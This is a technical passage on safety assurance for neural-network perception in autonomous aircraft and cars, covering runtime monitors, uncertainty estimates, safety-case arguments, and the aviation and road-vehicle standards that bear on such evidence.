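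Many of the monitor's rules involve time. One allows heading estimates beyond 10° if they last less than two seconds, and another could allow at most three such episodes in 20 seconds. A third raises an alarm if a large heading error lasts more than ten seconds. At 5 m/s, the highest speed the monitor allows, an aircraft with a true heading error of 10° drifts 8.7 m sideways in ten seconds. That is within the limit of 40 feet (12 m) the team used in several experiments, but far more than the 1.5 m that Boeing required of TaxiNet. Engineers therefore have to derive the time allowed before an alarm from the vehicle's speed and the space available.

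Dirt on the camera lens requires a different rule, because waiting for more images doesn't remove it. SYSAI found that dirt was harmless in many parts of the image but risky near the horizon and close to the front wheel. The monitor compares the position of the dirt with a map of these areas. A simpler monitor that reacted to every spot of a certain size would cause many false alarms.

### Missed and false alarms during landing

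Dario and colleagues measured both kinds of mistake for a network that finds the runway during landing. They tested three monitors. One checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude lie within the intended approach, one checks the image for unusual brightness, saturation or similar properties, and one checks for unusual values inside the network. The first three columns below are percentages of all 2,212 test images, and the last is calculated from them.

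| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Error rate after rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.2% | – | 20.2% |
| Aircraft position and attitude | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Values inside the network | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught almost half of the errors, and Dario and colleagues conclude that they complement one another. But the monitors also rejected 41% of all images. The errors they caught made up 9.7% of all images, and rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught 8.2%. The results they accepted are therefore only slightly more reliable than the full set. This comparison slightly undervalues the position monitor, which is meant to reject approaches outside the intended conditions even if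 the network handles them well.

On corrupted images, the image-property monitor often rejected nearly everything. With mild random noise, for example, it caught every error but also rejected almost every correct result. With moderate frosted-glass blur, however, it missed most errors (33 of 39 percentage points). Dario and colleagues consider the loss of availability too high for safety-critical use. They score each image separately. In flight, however, an aircraft can use its tracker to bridge one rejected image, but if fog caused every image to be rejected, it would have to abandon the landing.

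The geometric check by Valentin and colleagues uses uncertainty more directly. It calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from the predicted runway corners, projects the known runway back into the image, and divides the mismatch by the predicted standard deviations. Four corners give eight coordinates, while position and orientation have six unknowns, so only two independent checks remain. If the network shifts all the corners in a way that matches a different aircraft position, the mismatch is zero and the monitor misses the error. Large predicted standard deviations also reduce the scaled mismatch, so the monitor needs a separate limit on them.

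### Causes of risk in automated parking

An uncertainty value is easier to act on if the monitor also considers the situation. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) start from a hazard analysis of a self-parking car that must not hit pedestrians. They draw a fault tree, which traces a hazard back to combinations of simpler events, and link those events to conditions such as rain, fog, light and speed. They then convert the tree into a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with a table of probabilities for each. (Despite the name, this is not a Bayesian neural network.) Monte Carlo dropout supplies the value for the detector's uncertainty. During operation, the car enters the current conditions into the network and calculates a new confidence value.

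A Bayesian network is useful because it can represent one condition affecting several events. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian 1% of the time on dry days and 10% in rain, the brakes fail to stop the car in time in 1% of dry cases and 20% of wet ones, and it rains 10% of the time. Multiplying the average probabilities gives a joint failure rate of 0.06%. The correct rate is 0.21%, nearly four times as high, because both failures are more common in rain. When it is raining, the rate is 2%. A Bayesian network that includes rain as a shared cause gives the correct rates, provided its probability tables are right.

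Experts initially fill in most of the method's tables, and simulations can refine them. The refinements also need checking, because one rule learned from simulations accepts certain rainy conditions when visibility is below 2.6 km but rejects them when visibility is better. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated the calculation in the CARLA simulator with changing weather, but they did not measure how often it missed dangerous situations or raised false alarms. The method's confidence value is therefore an estimate that engineers would still have to test.

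### Time left for a safe response

The right alarm threshold depends on how harmful missed alarms and false alarms are. If a missed alarm is 1,000 times as harmful as a false one, the vehicle should respond whenever the probability of a dangerous error exceeds about 0.1%. This threshold works only if the probabilities are well calibrated at such low values. False alarms can also cause harm, since a car that brakes suddenly on a motorway may be hit from behind.

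A correct alarm can also come too late. *Perceptual Attention-based Predictive Control* (2019) describes an earlier driving system that handed control to a safe backup when a Bayesian network's uncertainty rose. The system detected the rise so slowly that the handover led to aggressive manoeuvres and eventually accidents.

Before choosing a monitor, engineers can calculate how much time the vehicle has to respond. A car travelling at 15 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 22.5 m to stop. If an obstacle is 40 m away, 17.5 m remain, which the car covers in 1.2 seconds. Waiting for ten suspicious images at 30 a second takes a third of a second, which may be acceptable. Handing over to a driver who needs three seconds would be too slow, because the car would travel 45 m before braking. At 20 m/s, braking alone takes the full 40 m. If the car instead slows to 10 m/s as soon as its uncertainty rises,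 it can stop in 10 m, which leaves three seconds to respond to an obstacle 40 m away.

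## What standards and regulators accept as evidence

An error rate or an alarm threshold supports a safety case only if an argument connects it to a hazard. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, which are statements that are either true or false; evidence, such as test results, which establishes trusted facts; and arguments, which are the reasoning that links the two. Engineers often draw this structure in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in which a top-level goal branches into smaller goals until each one is supported by evidence. The diagram also records the context and the assumptions.

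### A safety argument for a taxiing aircraft

The simple taxiing controller described earlier, which removes 20% of the estimated offset at each step, gives enough numbers for a small fragment of a safety argument:

1. **Hazard:** the aircraft drifts sideways and leaves the runway.
2. **Vehicle requirement:** it stays within 1.5 m of the centreline.
3. **Network requirement:** the error in the estimated position never exceeds 1 m, the most that this controller tolerates.
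4. **Claim about error:** fewer than one taxi run in 1,000 contains a larger error.
5. **Evidence:** 2,995 independent random runs contain no such error, which supports the claim with 95% confidence.
6. **Assumptions:** the test runs match the intended conditions, the simulated images are realistic, the reference positions are accurate, the wind stays within its assumed limit, and the aircraft uses the same network as the tests.

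Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for an objection that undermines a claim or its evidence. For example, TaxiNet failed where another runway crosses. If all the test runs ended before the crossing, the 2,995 successes would still be real but would not support the claim for the whole runway.

The statistical bound supports the claim about error directly, while a proved bound can support a narrower claim about sensor noise. Suppose verification software proves that noise of up to two grey levels per pixel changes the position estimate by at most 0.2 m for every image in a test set. Engineers can then accept an error of up to 0.8 m on each original image, because the error on every version with noise in that range will stay within 1 m.

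A moment calculation might instead give a standard deviation of 0.05 m for the noise's effect. If the output is normally distributed around the noise-free estimate, noise shifts it by more than 0.2 m in about six cases out of 100,000. Without the normal assumption, Chebyshev's inequality shows only that this probability is at most one in 16, provided the calculated variance is correct. The moment calculation is therefore more useful for deciding how much of the 1 m to reserve for noise than for proving that the reserve is sufficient.

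An ensemble's disagreement score can support the claim that a runtime monitor stops the aircraft before a large error causes harm, but it can't show that large errors are rare. The evidence for the monitor is how often it reacts in time during test runs that contain large errors. If it does so in at least 90% of those runs, the limit on dangerous runs falls from 0.001 to 0.0001. If the 90% and 0.001 figures are each 95% confidence bounds, they hold together with at least 90% confidence.

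### AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building the complete argument for a machine-learning component. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe six stages:

1. Define the component's role, its environment and the safety requirements that follow from the vehicle's hazard analysis.
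2. Translate these into measurable requirements for the network.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the network and record the reasons for each design choice.
5. Verify the network with data that played no part in its development.
6. Integrate it into the vehicle and show that it still meets the safety requirements.

Each stage has an argument pattern, which is a GSN diagram with blanks for the details of a particular system. Engineers fill in the blanks during development and return to an earlier stage if the evidence is insufficient.

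The worked example is a stop-sign detector, since a car that misses a sign may enter a junction at speed. The team first decides how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, for example by comparing the car with a careful human driver. It then considers how many camera frames show each sign and how much distance the car needs to stop. The resulting requirements are that the detector detects a sign within 80 m in 95% of frames, reports a sign that isn't there in less than 1% of frames, and locates signs to within 1.2 m.

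Stage 2 combines all three into one requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Average precision scores a detector from 0 to 1 on how well it avoids both missed objects and false detections, and a detection counts only if its box overlaps the true one enough. The detector must meet the requirement across stated levels of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obscuration and damage to the sign.

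Paterson and colleagues require engineers to justify the 0.90 threshold. This matters because a detector can pass the stage 2 requirement and still fail the original requirement of 95%. For example, a detector that finds the sign in 92% of frames and makes no false detections has an average precision of about 0.92. If the original 95% is an average over all frames, a detector that never sees one sign in 20 could still pass. At 30 frames a second, a false-detection rate of 1% means about 18 false signs a minute, which is tolerable only if the car waits until several frames show the same sign.

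Stage 3 deals with problems in the data. In the example, the images come from Germany but the car will drive in the UK, so engineers have to remove images of irrelevant signs. They also add synthetic images of heavy rain because the dataset has too few. They need to justify these additions separately, because a network that handles artificial rain may not handle real rain.

For stage 5, AMLAS accepts both tests and formal verification, but either needs a supporting argument. Engineers who use tests must argue that the test data are sufficient and that the test platform represents the one in the vehicle. If they use a proof, they must argue that the proved property captures the intent of the safety requirement and that the mathematical model represents the network and its environment. In the fog example, an illustrative graph shows the detector failing its requirement above a fog level of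 0.5. This result supports the safety case only if engineers can also show that real fog in the operational design domain stays below that level.

AMLAS also recommends that verification data include more than the usual share of difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. This is sensible for finding faults, but it conflicts with the random sampling needed to bound the failure rate statistically. A team that wants to do both needs two test sets, or known probabilities for reweighting the difficult cases.

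AMLAS calls for at least performance and robustness requirements. It doesn't prescribe an ensemble, dropout or any other way of estimating uncertainty. If the vehicle relies on an uncertainty value, engineers have to write a separate requirement for it and test it.

### Binding rules and drafts in aviation

In the European Union, the binding law on aviation safety consists of Regulation (EU) 2018/1139 (the Basic Regulation) and its implementing rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also publishes acceptable means of compliance, which are recognised but optional ways of meeting the rules.

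EASA's Concept Paper on machine learning has a weaker status than either. Issue 02, which covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, contains a first set of usable objectives, but EASA warns that they are not yet definitive guidance. They can still affect an individual product, because EASA may refer to them in a Certification Review Item, a document it uses to settle a particular issue in one certification project.

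Two more recent documents are proposals. EASA published NPA 2025-07, a Notice of Proposed Amendment, on 10 November 2025 to consult on planned changes. It also consulted on Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper from 3 June to 12 August 2026. According to EASA (2026), the proposed issue adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI and extends the guidance to "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. This makes it more relevant to autonomous aircraft than Issue 02. The end of the consultation doesn't by itself make the proposed issue final.

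A joint working group of SAE and EUROCAE is developing a standard for machine learning in aviation, ARP6983/ED-324. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, EASA describes the standard as unfinished and plans to use the group's progress to complete the means of compliance. An applicant who cites this work should identify the exact version and ask whether EASA accepts it for the project.

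### EASA's objectives for machine learning

EASA's (2024) slides on the MLEAP research project give shortened versions of the main objectives. An outside consortium carried out the project, so its conclusions are not official EASA positions. The last column of the table suggests evidence that could help an applicant, but EASA does not prescribe this evidence.

| Objective | What the applicant should do | Evidence that could help |
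|---|---|---|
| LM-02 | Set measures and acceptable levels for robustness and stability | Limits derived from the vehicle's requirements |
| LM-04 | Provide "quantifiable generalisation guarantees" | A bound on the error rate for new data |
| LM-11 | Analyse the stability of the learning algorithm | Comparison of repeatedly trained networks |
| LM-12 | Verify the stability of the trained model | Proved limits on the effect of small input changes |
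| LM-13 | Verify robustness in adverse conditions | Tests in rain, glare and similar conditions |
| LM-14 | Verify the expected generalisation bounds on test data | Independent tests of a limit stated in advance |

EASA's objective LM-04 calls for quantified guarantees of generalisation, meaning good performance on data that the network has not seen, but does not prescribe a method. It links directly to the safety case, because EASA expects applicants to use the guarantees in the system's safety assessment. Together, LM-04 and LM-14 favour a statistical bound over an unvalidated standard deviation from dropout or moment propagation.

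LM-11 and LM-12 need different evidence because LM-11 concerns the stability of the learning algorithm and LM-12 that of the trained network. A learning algorithm is unstable if small changes in the training data produce very different networks, even if each network responds smoothly to small changes in its input. An ensemble can help an engineer study the stability of the algorithm, while output bounds address the stability of the trained network. Two other objectives in the slides, LM-09 and LM-10, require tests of the trained network's performance and of its behaviour against each requirement. LM-07 requires evidence that the training process is reproducible.

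None of these nine objectives requires an uncertainty value for each prediction, although Issue 02 lists the uncertainties specific to machine learning among the challenges it addresses. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) includes uncertainty estimation, runtime monitors and trackers in the safety assessment of the whole system. An applicant can therefore use an ensemble score or a calculated variance to support a monitor, but neither replaces the evidence on generalisation.

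The CoDANN reports, from joint projects between EASA and the Swiss flight-software company Daedalean, describe a W-shaped development process. In the traditional V-shaped process, engineers work down from requirements to the software and then back up through tests of increasingly complete systems. The W adds a second cycle for machine learning. Engineers prepare the data, train the network and evaluate it, then implement the trained network on the aircraft's computer and verify it again.

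The second verification matters because rounding or compression on the aircraft's computer can change the network's outputs. Cima and colleagues therefore treat preserving guarantees between the two environments as a fundamental requirement. They also regard checking that operational inputs follow the expected distribution as essential to any guarantee on new data. A proof or test of the original network is incomplete evidence until engineers have dealt with both points.

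The type of application also affects which evidence is practical. One MLEAP example, the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, suits formal proof relatively well because its networks have only five inputs and must behave like an existing reference design. Another example transcribes radio calls between pilots and controllers, and has to cope with fast speech, background noise and French and Chinese accents. Representative tests suit this system better because it would be very hard to describe all the possible recordings mathematically.

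### Standards for road vehicles

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which means safety from faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as software bugs and random hardware failures. TaxiNet's errors in shadows would not fit this description well, because every component worked as designed.

ISO 21448, "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise without a fault. Burton and Herd explain in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) that these hazards occur when a condition in the environment exposes a limitation in the system's specification or performance. The standard requires an acceptance criterion for each safety goal, and engineers then divide that criterion among subsystems such as perception and planning.

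For example, suppose a requirement allows missed pedestrians to cause at most one accident per million hours, and a pedestrian crosses the car's path once every 100 hours. If every miss caused an accident, the car could miss at most one pedestrian in 10,000. About 30,000 independent encounters without a miss would then support the requirement with 95% confidence. The standard's approach determines what the engineer has to show, but leaves the engineer to choose the method and justify the assumed encounter rate.

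ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies to artificial intelligence in road vehicles and builds on ISO 21448. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can publish before there is enough agreement for a full standard.

UL 4600 is a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) summarises two of its conditions for a valid argument: evidence must support every claim, and factual, objective data must support the evidence. The standard also uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold attached to a particular claim. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim is in doubt.

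UL 4600 distinguishes lagging indicators, such as the number of accidents, from leading indicators, which can warn of trouble earlier. One leading indicator is the number of low-confidence classifications. An ensemble or a one-pass method could supply the confidence values, but engineers would first have to show that confidence falls when errors become more likely. If a network becomes confidently wrong in fog, the number of low-confidence classifications will fall even though the system is less safe.

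ISO and UL standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. The requirements described here set out what the evidence must show, but none requires dropout, ensembles, moment propagation or conformal prediction. Burton and Herd wrote in 2023 that industry had not agreed on which methods are sufficient to evaluate machine learning in safety-critical systems. A manufacturer therefore can't justify its choice of method merely by showing that the method estimates uncertainty.

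### Uncertainty about the argument itself

Doubt about whether a safety argument is sound, which Burton and Herd call assurance uncertainty, is different from uncertainty in a prediction. A network might estimate an aircraft's position with a standard deviation of 0.3 m. An assessor can't tell from that number whether the test images resemble those at the airport, or whether a 1 m error limit keeps the aircraft on the runway.

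The search for such doubts, which draws on earlier work by Hawkins, covers the context, the evidence and the inference. In the taxiing fragment, a doubt about the context would be whether the operational design domain includes wet, reflective concrete, and a doubt about the evidence would be whether the reference positions are accurate. A doubt about the inference would be whether the controller tolerates an error of 1 m, which depends on the simplified equation used to derive that limit.

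They also use a four-level scale developed by the economist Sheila Dow. The first level concerns random variation, which a variance can describe. The second concerns statistical confidence, the third whether the evidence is complete and relevant, and the fourth whether anyone understands the system and its environment well enough to judge. More testing reduces doubt at the second level but may not reduce it at the third or fourth.

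Even a small doubt about an assumption can matter more than the statistical error. Suppose a test supports a failure probability of 0.001, but an assessor sees a 2% chance that the simulator is misleading and the true probability is 0.1. The average failure probability is then

0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.1 ≈ 0.003

This is three times the figure from the test. The 2% is a judgement, so the result is not a confidence bound. But it shows that checking the simulator against real images could be more useful than running thousands more simulations.

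Burton and Herd give a pedestrian detector as an example of fourth-level doubt, because it is hard to define what should count as a pedestrian. They propose changing the requirement so that the car must detect every obstacle, human or not. Engineers can also restrict where the car operates or collect more observations while it is in use. These measures are often better than assigning a precise probability to something nobody has defined. Burton and Herd conclude that a safety argument needs both numerical evidence and qualitative reasoning about the assumptions behind it.

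Some researchers quantify confidence in an argument. Herd and Heinemann use subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1. Their detector found 2,334 traffic cones in tests and missed 106. With a standard prior weight of 2, this gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. Herd and Heinemann then increase the uncertainty to allow for doubts about the dataset's quality.

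During operation, the method raises confidence in the claim while the safety indicators stay within their limits and lowers it immediately after a violation. With an ordinary Bayesian update, ten more misses after the cone tests would reduce the expected detection rate only from 95.6% to 95.2%. The method's faster reaction is useful for an alarm, but its designers choose how far confidence drops after a violation, and the result is no longer an ordinary probability. The demonstration identifies missed cones by comparing detections with the true cone positions from a driving simulator. A real car would need another way to identify them.

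### CUBICS and confidence in each situation

CUBICS, the method by Herd and colleagues that keeps separate records for different driving conditions, also uses subjective logic. It is mainly meant to turn field data into evidence about one component. The network can run in shadow mode, where the vehicle records the network's outputs but doesn't act on them. ISO 26262 recognises arguments based on successful use, but it doesn't prescribe how to build them for a network whose performance changes with the conditions.

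CUBICS defines a contract for each component. The contract's assumptions give the probability of each situation, and its guarantees give the probability that the component works in that situation. The software updates both as results arrive. If the vehicle estimates an 80% probability of rain, a missed pedestrian counts as 0.8 of a failure in the record for rain and 0.2 in the record for dry weather. The method then weights the situations by their frequency to get an overall estimate.

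Herd and colleagues first tested this calculation on simulated results with known failure rates in eight situations. After 5,000 cycles, the estimates had moved close to the true values and were more uncertain for rare situations. This confirms that the calculation works when its assumptions hold, but the test was fairly easy because the software was always given the true situation and the failure rates never changed.

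The second test used the YOLOv12 object detector and road images from the BDD100K dataset. The table shows the results for people. The expected detection rate includes a small contribution from the prior, which matters only when there are few cases.

| Situation | People detected | People missed | Expected detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
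| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

The overall figure hides the poor result for fog. Herd and colleagues suggest restricting use in fog or collecting more data, but they classify it as a case where performance looks adequate and only the uncertainty is high. If the 22 cases are independent, an exact binomial calculation gives 95% confidence that the detection rate is below about 42%, which suggests that performance itself is inadequate. The main caveat is that several of the people may appear in the same image, which would weaken this evidence.

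CUBICS and simple pooling both gave an overall estimate of 65.3%, but the uncertainty value from CUBICS was 21 times as large. With the prior weight used here, that much uncertainty would be expected from about 1,150 cases instead of 24,650. The difference shows why a large dataset should not be treated as equally strong evidence for every condition.

Herd and colleagues also tested the effect of assigning records to the wrong situation by moving up to half of the clear-day results into the records for snowy nights or foggy dawns. This made both situations look safer, and even a small share of misplaced records visibly affected the results for foggy dawns, where there were few real cases. A faulty weather sensor could therefore hide the weakness that CUBICS is meant to reveal.

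The choice of prior matters for the same reason. In fog, changing the prior detection rate from 10% to 90% raised the estimate from 21.7% to 28.3%, while on clear days the estimate hardly changed. The dataset contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. CUBICS still gave an expected detection rate of 33%, entirely because of the prior. That value may be a reasonable signal to collect more data, but it is not evidence that the detector will find a third of trucks on foggy nights.

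CUBICS also gives old and new data equal weight, so years of good results could hide a recent decline. The number of records grows quickly with the number of conditions, and ten conditions with three possible values each would produce 59,049 records. The study covered one component with labelled images, and did not show how an error affects the vehicle or how engineers would obtain correct labels from ordinary driving.

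### Certification arguments for analytic and sampling evidence

The strongest argument for analytic evidence is that another engineer can repeat and inspect it. A certification authority with the same weights, noise covariance and software should obtain the same result. Each assumption appears explicitly in the calculation, so engineers can trace a claim about steering error back to a measured level of camera noise. If the noise specification changes, they can repeat the calculation without collecting new images.

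But a repeatable calculation can still be wrong. For example, linearising the two-unit network at zero gives the same wrong variance every time. An assessor should therefore ask for evidence that the approximation is accurate for the particular network and noise. For a proved bound, the evidence should instead be about the input set and the software.

Sampling lets engineers test the system they intend to deploy. The test can include the real camera, the compressed network, the tracker and the controller, without a formula for any of them. It can also reveal mistakes that an analysis of the network alone would miss, such as an incorrect camera setting.

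The objection is that the result depends on which cases engineers sample and how closely the test platform matches the vehicle. A simulator removes many practical difficulties but adds another model that may be wrong. After a software update, the old result may no longer apply, and repeating thousands of runs each time may be expensive. Random variation is a smaller problem because engineers can record the test cases and random seeds so that an assessor can reproduce the result, though the sample may still be unrepresentative.

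Analysis may be more convincing than a limited set of tests when the claim is about precisely defined sensor noise. The objection to analytic evidence is usually more serious when the claim is about how often the vehicle fails, because the calculation needs a model of every important source of error. Engineers can also compare the calculated variance with the variance measured over thousands of noisy images on the aircraft's computer. A clear difference indicates a problem, which they can then find before an assessor does.

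EASA's published examples don't show that a regulator has accepted either kind of evidence in an approval. Issue 02 includes Daedalean's visual landing system and Boeing's automatic taxiing system, but describes its use cases as demonstrators that apply the guidelines only in part. Cima and colleagues state that their report creates no expectation of future certification. Even the approval of a product with a neural network would not necessarily set a precedent for its uncertainty method, because the approval might rest on a pilot's ability to take over or on an independent conventional system. An applicant who wants to cite such an approval needs to know which safety claim the uncertainty evidence supported, and whether the claim would have failed without it.
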